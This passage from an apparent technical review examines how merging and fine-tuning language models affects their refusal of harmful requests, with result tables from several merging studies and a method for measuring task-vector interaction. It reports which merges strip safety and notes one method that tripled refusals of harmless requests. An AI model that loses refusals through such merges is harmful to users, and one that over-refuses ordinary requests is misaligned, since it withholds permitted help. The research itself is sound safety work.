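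Control weakened when Sun and colleagues added five vectors at once, one for each trait. They built 128 models, covering all 32 combinations of high and low traits at four strengths. The average correlation between intended strength and score dropped to 0.58, with neuroticism lowest at 0.42. Using DARE to drop half of the vectors' entries raised the average to 0.65. Describing the desired personality in the prompt gave a higher correlation, 0.83.

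Interference between overlapping vectors probably explains part of the loss, and the improvement with DARE is consistent with this. But the comparison exaggerates the loss. Instruction-following deteriorated when the five strengths summed to more than 2, so the combined models used strengths of only 0.1 to 0.4, compared with up to 2 for single traits. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if the underlying effect is unchanged, because the noise in the scores is larger relative to the signal. Scoring each vector alone at the same low strengths, then checking whether the separate effects add up to the combined one, would help separate the two causes.

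## Refusal and harmlessness after averaging with another model

An aligned model is one trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Averaging its weights with those of a model that refuses fewer harmful requests may reduce refusals in proportion to the aligned model's share, preserve them until that share is very small, or remove most of them as soon as a little of the other model is added. Measuring safety at a series of mixing weights shows which of these happens, and gives a dose-response curve with the aligned model's share as the dose.

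### Mixing an aligned model with its base

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed each of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with its official instruction-tuned version. They wanted to reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes, and they checked whether mixing made the models less safe. A safer model scores higher on ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, and lower on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. The last column of the table shows how SLERP merges of Gemma scored on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions.

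| Aligned model's share | ToxiGen, Gemma | ToxiGen, Qwen | WMDP, Gemma | WMDP, Qwen | IFEval, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 47.5 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 | 55.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 77.1 |

Instruction following is close to additive. The even merge scores 47.5, and its parents average 48.2. ToxiGen scores are far from additive. For merges that are 90% aligned, the weighted average of the parents' scores is 82 for Gemma and 81 for Qwen (84 and 81 when averaging log-odds), but both merges scored 58. A developer who checked only instruction following would think the 90% merge of Gemma was almost intact.

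The drop may be less sudden than it appears. Gemma's ToxiGen score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 from the base model to the even merge, as it would if the models gave the same answer to nearly every item, so the benchmark may not detect gradual changes. Both families also jump at the last step, which could happen if the researchers prompted the unmerged aligned models differently. However, Gemma's calibration error on a knowledge test also rises faster at the end, by 0.035 between 80% and 90% and by 0.103 between 90% and 100%. Testing merges at 95% and 99% would show whether the curve is steep or the measurement changed.

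Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that a merge is at least as safe as the public base model. Their Qwen merges score up to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, so this is only roughly true. The merges also do slightly better than either parent on both WMDP and general knowledge. WMDP doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

A sharp drop next to the aligned model could be consistent with a "safety basin", a region around the model's weights where it stays safe. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) summarises earlier work which found that small random changes to an aligned model's weights leave its safety intact, whereas fine-tuning moves the weights out of the basin. Moving towards the base model reverses the training that produced the refusals, so the basin could be much narrower in that direction than in a random one.

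Refusal may also need several parts of the aligned model at once. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of an aligned model's weights into a matched unaligned model. They tested the hybrids on 30 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered. In a Llama-3.1-8B pair, the hybrid with the first half of the aligned model's layers refused only 2 of the 30 prompts from the SGXSTest benchmark, as did the hybrid with the second half. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the first-half hybrid refused 10 prompts and the second-half hybrid refused none.

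A threshold could explain this without any interaction in log-odds, because two changes that are each too small to cause a refusal may be enough together. But it can't explain another result from Zong and colleagues, who also added aligned weights in blocks of four layers, choosing the most helpful block each time. In five of six such searches, some additions reduced the number of refusals, which wouldn't happen if the blocks' effects were all positive and additive. The samples are small, though, so a change of one or two refusals could be noise.

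### Mixing an aligned model with its own descendant

Fine-tuning an aligned model can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that compliance with harmful requests can peak after as few as 100 training examples. One possible remedy is to average the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested this on three model families and four tasks. In their setup, the aligned model is the base model of the merge, and there is only one task vector. Linear averaging shrinks that vector, so the experiment measures how behaviour changes when only part of a single update is applied.

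Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between patients and doctors caused the worst loss of safety. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from two sets, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Similarity to reference medical answers | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.524 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.571 | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Linear average | 0.574 | 0.3% | 4.1% |
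| DARE | 0.576 | 5.6% | 23.4% |
| SLERP | 0.579 | 5.8% | 24.3% |

The linear average kept the medical skill and removed most of the harmful answers. It also looks much safer than SLERP, although the two rules should give nearly the same model weights for a light fine-tune. The difference is probably because Farn and colleagues chose the mixing weight separately for each rule, by performance on medical validation data. If log-odds are additive, a HEx-PHI rate of 4.1% corresponds to a merge with about 31% of the fine-tuned model, and 24.3% to one with about 83%. Both mixing weights are within the range they searched, so the table can't show that linear averaging protects refusals better than SLERP does.

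Merging helped less in other cases, partly because fine-tuning had done less damage. Fine-tuning the same model on reasoning problems raised its HEx-PHI rate to 12.4%, and the linear average lowered it to 6.4%. In the Qwen2.5 model trained on medical conversations, merging lowered the rate only from 12.4% to 11.1%, while the aligned original had a rate of 9.1%.

### Does one bad model spoil the bunch?

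The best-known early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It merged aligned general-purpose models with less aligned specialists and scored safety as the percentage of safe answers to 1,733 unsafe prompts. The table compares these merges with two forecasts for an even mix.

| | Mistral and MAmmoTH (science) | Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM (biology) |
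|---|---|---|
| Parents | 91.5 and 64.8 | 97.9 and 48.3 |
| Average of the rates | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| Additive log-odds | 82 | 87 |
| TIES | 72.7 | 89.3 |
| DARE followed by TIES | 72.9 | 89.3 |
| SLERP | 75.1 | 82.3 |

In the first pair, all three merges are less safe than the parents' average, which supports the subtitle. The second pair doesn't support it, even though its specialist is much less safe. Its merges are well above the average of the parents' safety rates and close to the log-odds forecast.

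For these merges, however, Hammoud and colleagues searched over mixing weights and other settings instead of weighting the models equally, and reported the merge with the best accuracy in the specialist's field. When they automated the search and gave it only questions from the specialist fields, a merge of three models with safety scores of 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0 scored 49.1. No weighted average of the parents' scores can be that low. When they added examples of refusals to the search, the same merging rule produced a model that scored 76.6. Much of the damage therefore came from choosing merges without considering safety.

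Later work separates the effect of merging from the effect of that choice. In *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) fixed the mixing weight at one half and compared each merge with the mean of its parents. They started from a 12-billion-parameter Polish model and aligned copies of it with three methods of learning from human preferences (DPO, KTO and ORPO). A judge model compared each answer with a human-written one. In every pairing, the merge's safety score was within 1.5 percentage points of its parents' mean. This is reassuring for developers who merge two safe models, but it provides little evidence about dominance, because one parent can dominate only if the two differ.

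Other traits in the same merges did depart from the parents' mean. On proactivity, the linear average of the ORPO and DPO models scored 20 points below that mean, while SLERP scored 4 points above it. Motyka and colleagues applied SLERP to the task vectors instead of the full weights. When two task vectors are perpendicular, each gets a coefficient of 0.71 instead of the 0.5 used in linear averaging, so this version of SLERP changes the base model more than averaging does.

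In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) extended the measurements to merges of eight specialists, including one trained for safety. They scored each specialist and each equal-weight merge of two specialists, 36 models in all, and fitted a quadratic function of the mixing weights to the scores. The function predicted the average score over five fields for 150 new eight-way merges, with a mean error of 1.9 points for Gemma-2-9B and 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. But its predictions for single fields were less reliable. For Gemma's mathematics scores, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was −0.24. A forecast for refusal can therefore be poor even when the forecast of the average score is accurate.

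### Adding the alignment update in full

Averaging weakens the aligned parent's update. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeAlign, which avoids this by adding the domain and alignment task vectors to the base model at full strength. This is equivalent to adding the domain update to the aligned model, so the experiment tests whether that update disrupts the model's otherwise intact refusals.

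Thakkar and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the base, its official Instruct version as the aligned model, and separate models trained on medicine and finance. They counted safe answers to 659 red-team prompts, which were written to provoke harmful answers, and to 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. The last row of the table is a forecast that adds the two updates' separate effects in log-odds.

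| Percentage of safe answers | Medicine, red-team | Medicine, BeaverTails | Finance, red-team | Finance, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.6 | 70.9 | 22.6 | 70.9 |
| Domain model | 29.7 | 67.8 | 53.0 | 79.7 |
| Aligned model | 98.8 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| MergeAlign | 98.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| Additive log-odds | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |

The merged models were about as safe as the aligned model and lost less than half a point of average accuracy in their fields. So two updates can coexist at full strength, at least when one of them has little to do with refusal.

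The differences from the forecast are small and inconsistent. On the red-team prompts, the forecast implies about 6 unsafe answers for medicine and 2 for finance, but the merged models gave 11 and 14. On BeaverTails, it implies about 24 and 13, but the models gave 10 and 9. Because there are so few unsafe answers and the prompts differ in difficulty, we can't tell from these numbers whether the updates interact.

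Reducing either update's strength below 1 made the results worse. Thakkar and colleagues also tried ordinary SLERP between the medical and aligned models, which is close to a weighted average. The SLERP scores are further from the ceiling, so they are a better test of the forecasts.

| Aligned model's share | Average of the rates | Additive log-odds | Safe answers, SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 67% | 79% |
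| 70% | 78% | 94% | 89% |

Log-odds came closer both times, but the actual change between the two mixes was smaller than either forecast.

Safety also depends on which layers the aligned weights are in. A third SLERP merge took the first and last layers from the aligned model and gave the medical model the most weight in the middle. The aligned model's share was about half overall, yet 92% of the answers were safe, more than when its share was 70% in every layer. A single mixing weight is therefore not enough to predict the safety of a merge whose proportions vary by layer.

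MergeAlign failed on one model, a Qwen2.5 mathematics specialist. Adding the alignment update made it less safe and worse at mathematics, whereas a Qwen2.5 programming specialist became safer with little loss of performance. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes. Alternatively, the mathematics model may have moved too far from the shared base for the effects of the two updates to add together.

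### Repairing only some layers

SafeMERGE, from Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, changes only the layers that seem to have lost safety. It starts with an aligned model and two adapters trained on it, one for a task and one on harmful requests with safe answers. It then works as follows:

1. For each layer, subtract an unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's. The difference defines a safety subspace, the set of directions in which alignment moved that layer.
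2. Project the task adapter's change onto this subspace and measure the cosine between the change and its projection. A low cosine means that the task moved the layer in other directions.
3. If the cosine is below a threshold, typically 0.6 to 0.8, replace the layer's task adapter with a weighted average of the task and safety adapters. Leave the other layers alone.

The table gives results for models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful answers to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, followed by accuracy on GSM8K. The whole-model merge combines all the weights of the fine-tuned and original models.

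| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Whole-model merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 9.5 / 25.9 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 13.5 / 77.1 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 17.4 / 69.3 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2 / 54.6 | 22.1 / 77.0 | 17.7 / 65.7 | 10.1 / 78.4 |

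Three of the four repaired models are safer than the original aligned model. That is possible because the safety adapters are even safer, giving harmful answers to 1.3% to 6.8% of the requests.

Merged models can behave more like the safe parent than its share of the mix would suggest. For Llama-3.1, the best setting combined 80% of the task adapter with 20% of the safety adapter in only 29 of 64 adapter layers. Even if this mix had applied to every layer, averaging the parents' log-odds would predict harmful answers to about 22% of requests. The merged model gave harmful answers to 8.8%. Part of the improvement may come from shrinking the task adapter, as in the merges by Farn and colleagues. Shrinking the task adapter in the same layers without adding the safety adapter would show how much.

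Djuhera and colleagues also tried other merging rules in step 3. Random dropping with DARE gave nearly the same results as linear averaging. For Llama-2 on GSM8K, TIES reduced harmful answers from 7.5% to 5.8% and kept the mathematical skill, but in the other seven combinations of model and task it mostly undid the fine-tuning. Qwen-2.5's GSM8K accuracy fell to 56.7%, close to the original model's 54.6%, and its rate of harmful answers rose to 15.5%. Llama-2's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, fell to the original model's 55.2%.

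This reversion can look like a safety gain. After the PubMedQA merge, the Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to only 4.3% of requests, but the original model was already very safe and the merged model had lost the medical skill. Djuhera and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possible cause is that TIES trims small changes without enlarging the rest, which weakens the merged adapter's effect. DARE's rescaling prevents this, which would explain why DARE behaved like linear averaging.

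A model can also give few harmful answers because it refuses too much. SafeMERGE's main tests of general ability, IFEval and a knowledge test, don't measure refusals of harmless requests. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured them for SafeLoRA, a related method that projects adapter changes onto the safety subspace. In a fine-tuned Llama model, SafeLoRA reduced harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3%, but refusals of difficult harmless requests rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same threshold, it didn't make Mistral safer. A forecast of a merged model's safety should therefore cover refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

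### When refusal survives and classification does not

In most of these experiments, one parent contributed safety and the other a skill. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) instead merged parents with two different safety skills. Both were full fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model. One parent was trained on CARES, a set of medical prompts, to classify how harmful a prompt is on a four-level scale. The other was trained on WildJailbreak to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, while still answering harmless requests.

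They made even merges with four rules and measured classification accuracy, refusal of jailbreaks and compliance with harmless requests.

| | Classification accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Classifying parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
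| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE followed by TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merged models kept most of the refusals and almost none of the ability to classify. The linear average kept 92% of the refusing parent's refusal rate and 16% of the classifying parent's accuracy.

Geneticists would first compare these scores with the midparent values, but Choudhary and colleagues do not. The forecasts below are new calculations from their published rates.

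| | Classification accuracy | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the parents' rates | 38.9% | 44.4% |
| Average of the parents' log-odds | 14% | 20% |
| Linear average of the weights | 12.7% | 81.1% |

The loss of classification accuracy is expected if the merge is additive in log-odds, because the refusing parent's accuracy of 0.8% is much further from the midpoint of that scale than the classifying parent's 77.0%. On these aggregate rates, the same reasoning predicts that refusal should collapse too, but it survives.

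The calculation is limited because it treats all prompts as equally difficult. Suppose that the refusing parent has refusal log-odds of +10 on 88% of the jailbreaks and almost never refuses the rest, while the classifying parent has log-odds of −4.8 on every jailbreak. Their overall refusal rates would match the published ones. An additive merge would have log-odds of +2.6 on the first group and refuse 82% of all the jailbreaks, almost exactly the same as the linear average. The surviving refusals may therefore be additive after all. To find out, researchers would have to measure each parent's probability of refusing each prompt.

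The classification result is also less reliable than it looks. Random guessing among four levels would score about 25%, so an accuracy below 1% probably means the model isn't giving valid labels. A merged model that refuses a prompt doesn't classify it, so the lost classification and the surviving refusals may partly be the same change measured twice.

### Are larger updates stronger?

Choudhary and colleagues instead attribute the result to the size of the updates. The refusing parent trained on about 262,000 examples and the classifying parent on about 9,000. In each layer, the refusing parent's task vector was four to five times as long as the classifying parent's. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so the updates did not simply cancel.

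Update size clearly affects TIES merges, where the refusing parent's sign prevailed in 73.5% of sign conflicts. A linear average gives the larger update no such advantage, because it halves both updates regardless of size. The smaller update was also strong enough on its own to reduce jailbreak refusals from 28.7% to 0.8%. Size can decide the outcome of a linear merge only if behaviour responds nonlinearly to the weights. For instance, the larger update might change the network so much that the smaller one no longer works.

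SLERP adds no independent evidence here. The models' full weights were closer to parallel than the merging software allows for SLERP, so the software used linear averaging instead.

To test their explanation, Choudhary and colleagues trained the refusing parent again on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks refused, again with the two calculated forecasts.

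| | 262,000 examples | 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing parent alone | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of the parents' rates | 44.4% | 38.9% |
| Average of the parents' log-odds | 20% | 14% |
| Linear average of the weights | 81.1% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| DARE followed by TIES | 85.3% | 29.2% |

Refusal became less dominant, as the explanation predicts. The linear merge's refusal rate had been 37 points above the average of the rates and was now 20 points above it. It was still far above the log-odds forecast, so the difference in training data can't be the whole cause. Classification accuracy in the linear merge didn't recover. It was 10.5%, again close to the additive log-odds prediction of 10.4%.

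The rerun doesn't isolate the effect of size because, as Choudhary and colleagues point out, the new refusing parent was also a weaker refuser. Matching the number of examples also doesn't guarantee that the update vectors are equally long. They report that the share of individual weight changes above 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, but this doesn't compare the vectors' lengths.

Dataset size made the most difference under DARE followed by TIES. With the large dataset, the merged model kept 97% of the refusing parent's refusal rate, the most under any rule. With the small one, it kept 38%, the least under any rule, and classification accuracy rose to 20.0%. So refusal does not always dominate, even for one pair of tasks and one merging rule.

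Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the attention heads each model needed for its task. Attention heads are small components that move information between words. Every merge of the original parents still needed 49% to 65% of the heads the classifying parent had needed, but none classified more than 12.9% of prompts correctly, so counting shared heads would not have predicted which trait survived.

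They propose rescaling the two task vectors to equal length before merging, which would test the effect of size more directly. But this would not show whether refusal survives because half of the refusing parent's update is nearly as effective as the whole, or because the two updates interact. A control that scores the base model with half of each update alone would distinguish these explanations.

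Suppose that adding half of the refusing parent's update to the base model gives a refusal rate of 81%, and adding half of the classifying parent's update instead leaves the rate at the base model's 29%. The merge's 81% would then be purely additive, and the classifying update would be too weak at half strength to affect refusals. If half of the classifying update instead reduced refusals to 5%, adding the two effects in log-odds would predict 36% for the merge, and its actual rate of 81% would indicate a large interaction. Choudhary and colleagues could build both half-update models using only arithmetic on weights they already have.

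## When two fine-tunes interact

To measure how much two updates interact, researchers have to score four models: the base, the base with each update alone, and the base with both. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) compared the next-token probabilities of such models and found that the size of the interaction depends on the prompt as well as the pair of updates.

They call it "interference", but other researchers use the word differently. For example, *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for conflicts between task vectors over the same weights. Updates to separate weights can still interact in the sense used here, because later layers combine their results.

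### Measuring an interaction

Zhu and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B for four tasks: mathematics, programming, following instructions and giving safe answers. Each adapter had 3,000 training examples, and they trained it three times with different random seeds. For each pair of adapters they then worked as follows:

1. Build a grid of models. Each update's mixing weight takes seven values, from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. Of the resulting 49 models, one is the base, 12 contain one update and 36 contain both.
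2. For each of the 36 merged models, predict every token's raw score (ℓ) on the assumption that the updates do not interact. With mixing weights α and β, the prediction is ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0).
3. Convert the predicted scores to probabilities and measure their distance from the merged model's actual probabilities. This distance is the interaction.
4. Measure the distance between the merged model's probabilities and the base model's. This is the total movement.
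5. Average both distances over 60 prompts and the 36 models, then divide the average interaction by the average movement. The mean of this figure over the three seeds is the *interaction ratio*.

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions p and q with their average m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.693, for distributions that have no tokens in common.

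Step 2 uses models that each contain one update, scaled by the same weight as in the merge. If an update scaled to 0.4 has more than 0.4 of its full effect, the prediction already includes the excess, so this counterpart of dominance does not count as interaction. The merges by Choudhary and colleagues lacked this control.

Adding raw scores amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the predicted probability of a token is proportional to its probability with update A times its probability with update B, divided by its probability in the base model. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* (Velenich and Gore, 2013) applies the same rule to the growth of about 5.4 million yeast strains, each with two altered genes. If each alteration alone reduces growth to 60% of normal, the rule predicts 36% for both together.

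This kind of subtraction magnifies small errors. In the yeast data, measurement error accounted for all of the apparent interaction when one of the two alterations had no effect of its own. In a companion study of language models, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu found that rounding in 16-bit arithmetic produced 75% to 90% of one layer-by-layer estimate of interaction.

### An example with two tokens

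Suppose a model can begin its answer with only two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". Update A comes from programming data and update B from safety data, and both have a mixing weight of 1. All the scores here are invented.

| | Raw score, "Sure" | Raw score, "Sorry" | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Base plus A | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| Base plus B | 1 | 3 | 88% |
| Both, predicted | 2 | 3 | 73% |
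| Both, actual | 1.5 | 3.5 | 88% |

The predicted score for "Sure" is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and for "Sorry" it is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities is 0.018, and the divergence between the base and the actual merge is 0.090. The interaction ratio is therefore 0.018/0.090, or 20%.

Measured in log-odds of "Sorry", the interaction is half as large as the total movement, not a fifth. The base is at 0, the prediction is +1 and the actual merge is at +2. For small changes, the Jensen-Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference, so the square root of the ratio is a better guide to relative size. A ratio of 8.5% corresponds to an interaction nearly 30% as large as the movement.

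The ratio also doesn't show the direction of the difference. This merged model is more likely to refuse than predicted, but the ratio would also be positive if the model were less likely to refuse than predicted.

The divergence is also less sensitive to changes in log-odds when an answer is nearly certain. A gap of one unit in log-odds gives a divergence of 0.029 between probabilities of 50% and 73%, but only 0.0005 between 99.3% and 99.8%. An interaction could therefore remove much of a model's safety margin on requests it nearly always refuses and barely change the numerator.

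### Code with safety and code with mathematics

The main comparison is between two pairs of updates, programming with safety and programming with mathematics. Zhu and colleagues first rescaled all the task vectors to the same length, because short vectors tend to look more additive. As vectors get shorter, the second-order cross term shrinks faster than the separate effects.

The table gives the average interaction, movement and ratio for the 1.5B model on four kinds of prompt.

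| Prompts | Interaction, code+maths | Interaction, code+safety | Movement, code+maths | Movement, code+safety | Ratio, code+maths | Ratio, code+safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.0023 | 0.0055 | 0.081 | 0.186 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Code | 0.0035 | 0.0166 | 0.140 | 0.197 | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| Instructions | 0.0011 | 0.0163 | 0.063 | 0.175 | 1.7% | 9.3% |
| Safety | 0.0020 | 0.0192 | 0.047 | 0.310 | 4.2% | 6.2% |

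The code+safety ratio is higher by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and by 7.6 on instruction prompts, but by only 0.1 on mathematics prompts. The same merged model can therefore look almost additive or clearly non-additive, depending on the test prompts.

On mathematics prompts, the code+safety interaction is 2.4 times as large as that of code+maths, but their ratios are equal because total movement is larger by nearly the same factor, 2.3. On safety prompts, code+safety has the largest interaction in the table, almost ten times that of code+maths. Its ratio is only 2.0 points higher because the safety update also moves the model much further from the base. Forecasts of refusals should therefore be based on the size of the interaction as well as the ratio.

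Dividing the interaction by movement is a fair correction only if interactions grow in proportion to movement. In Velenich and Gore's data, doubling the harm from both alterations increased the typical interaction only about 1.4-fold. If task vectors behaved the same way, pairs with larger effects would get lower ratios for that reason alone.

Zhu and colleagues found the pattern in the 1.5B model and then fixed the comparison in advance for four other settings. The table shows how many percentage points higher the code+safety ratio was in each.

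| Prompts | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B, all weights trained | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.5 | +0.1 | +2.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Code | +6.2 | +6.0 | +9.5 | +4.4 | +4.9 |
| Instructions | +5.3 | +7.6 | +10.6 | +3.0 | +5.3 |
| Safety | +5.5 | +2.0 | +3.9 | not tested | not tested |

On code and instruction prompts, the difference was positive for every seed in every setting, and all the 95% intervals excluded zero. Those intervals mostly reflect variation between prompts. Three seeds are too few to test strongly whether the result holds across training runs, since the one-sided p-value is 0.125 even when all three agree.

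In the smallest model, full fine-tuning reduced the difference without removing it, so low-rank adapters are not the only cause there. The larger Qwen model had larger differences on code and instruction prompts, so small models' limited capacity for two skills is unlikely to be the only reason the fine-tunes interact.

### New pairs, random directions and repeated tasks

Zhu and colleagues then tried to predict which new pairs would interact, writing down their expectations before training adapters for summarisation and English-to-French translation. They expected high ratios when either new task was paired with safety or instruction-following, middling ratios with programming, and low ratios with mathematics. The table below gives the mean ratios across six kinds of prompt, with separate columns for two of them.

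| Pair | Predicted level | Mean ratio | Mathematics prompts | Summarisation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety+translation | High | 16.6% | 3.8% | 38.7% |
| Instructions+summarisation | High | 11.0% | 3.7% | 22.0% |
| Instructions+translation | High | 10.4% | 3.3% | 22.3% |
| Safety+summarisation | High | 9.4% | 3.7% | 22.8% |
| Code+summarisation | Middle | 11.1% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Code+translation | Middle | 7.1% | 2.9% | 13.5% |
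| Mathematics+summarisation | Low | 8.5% | 3.6% | 20.3% |
| Mathematics+translation | Low | 6.1% | 3.9% | 14.1% |

Each of the four "high" pairs had a higher mean than each of the two "low" pairs, so all eight predictions were correct. There are 12 ways to assign the labels high, high, middle and low to the four original tasks, and only the assignment that Zhu and colleagues had chosen gets all eight comparisons right. The exact p-value is therefore 1/12, or 0.083, which is the lowest this design could produce.

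The forecast is coarse, however. "High" pairs beat "middle" pairs in only five of eight comparisons. Predictions that "high" pairs would beat "low" pairs were always right on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but right only half the time on code prompts and three times in eight on mathematics prompts. In this table, the ratio depends more on the kind of prompt than on the pair. For example, the ratio for safety+translation is ten times as high on summarisation prompts as on mathematics prompts.

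A random direction, scaled to the length of a task vector, combined almost additively with the programming updates, with ratios of 0.1% to 0.5%. So changing many weights at once is not enough to produce a high ratio. But a random direction that hardly affects the outputs would get a low ratio in any case. Hidekel and Raviv found that fine-tuning an image classifier for one task quickly changes how its outputs respond to random weight changes and to other tasks' vectors. The response changes direction but stays nearly the same size. Random changes may therefore interact strongly with a fine-tune relative to their own small effects on the outputs.

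Two training runs on the same task combined least additively. Pairs of programming updates had a mean ratio of 9.3% on code prompts, above the 8.5% for code+safety, although Zhu and colleagues had expected almost no interaction within these pairs. Adding two updates for the same task moves the model further in roughly one direction, so curvature along that direction counts as interaction. A high ratio does not by itself mean a merge is bad, since averages of same-task models often work very well, as in model soups.

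Zhu and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the more closely related two tasks are, the more they interact. That would mean programming is more closely related to safety than to mathematics, which is not obvious.

### The same prompts in three formats

A developer can send a model the same request as plain text or inside a template of fixed wording and markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. The adapters had been trained on examples in one such template, Alpaca. Zhu and colleagues gave the merged models 60 public code prompts in three formats and again compared code+safety with code+maths.

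| Format | Difference in ratio, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | +6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Training template | +0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| Chat template not used in training | +12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

The training template reduced the difference about twenty-fold. They had expected the other chat template to do the same, and that prediction was wrong.

The companion study attributes the drop to the ratio's denominator, the merged model's total movement from the base. That movement was about 13 times as large in the training template, rising from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction did not shrink. An interaction of 0.002, for instance, would fall from 8% to 0.6% of the total movement. The larger movement makes sense because a prompt that looks like the training data brings out more of what the adapters learned.

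Zhu repeated the test with two more templates that gave the same instruction in different words. Across the three templates, movement grew 11-fold to 35-fold, and the ratio fell in all 18 combinations of template, pair and seed. Ordinary text as long as the template increased the interaction and the movement together, so prompt length did not cause the ratio to fall. The untrained chat template also increased both.

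Benchmarks usually put their questions into an instruction format. If that format matches the training format, a developer who computes the interaction ratio on a benchmark may conclude that the updates barely interact, even though the same merged model would have a much higher ratio on plain text. The conclusion is partly right for users who only send requests in the training template, because the interaction there is small compared with the adapters' other effects. But developers can't rely on it for jailbreaks, which can come in any format.

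The ratio also rises with the number of merged tasks. In the training template, it was about 0.3% for two tasks, 20% for four and 82% for six, so the reassuring result holds only for two-task merges.

Benchmarks that score whole answers are even less sensitive. Zhu and colleagues had the models write programs for two public test sets and applied the four-model subtraction to the share of programs that passed. On HumanEval+, the interaction was 4.1 points larger for code+safety than for code+maths (interval −2.4 to 12.6). On MBPP+, the difference was −0.1 (interval −2.7 to 2.4). These results are compatible with either no difference or a moderate one.

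The interaction ratio covers only the first token of an answer. When Zhu and colleagues extended it over whole reference answers, the difference was +3.7 points on code prompts and +1.9 on public mathematics prompts. The mathematics difference was only +0.4 at the first token, so that near-zero result doesn't hold for complete answers.

### Prompts as environments

Two genes can interact differently in different environments, which geneticists call a gene-by-gene-by-environment interaction. In a merged model, the task vectors correspond to the genes and the prompt to the environment.

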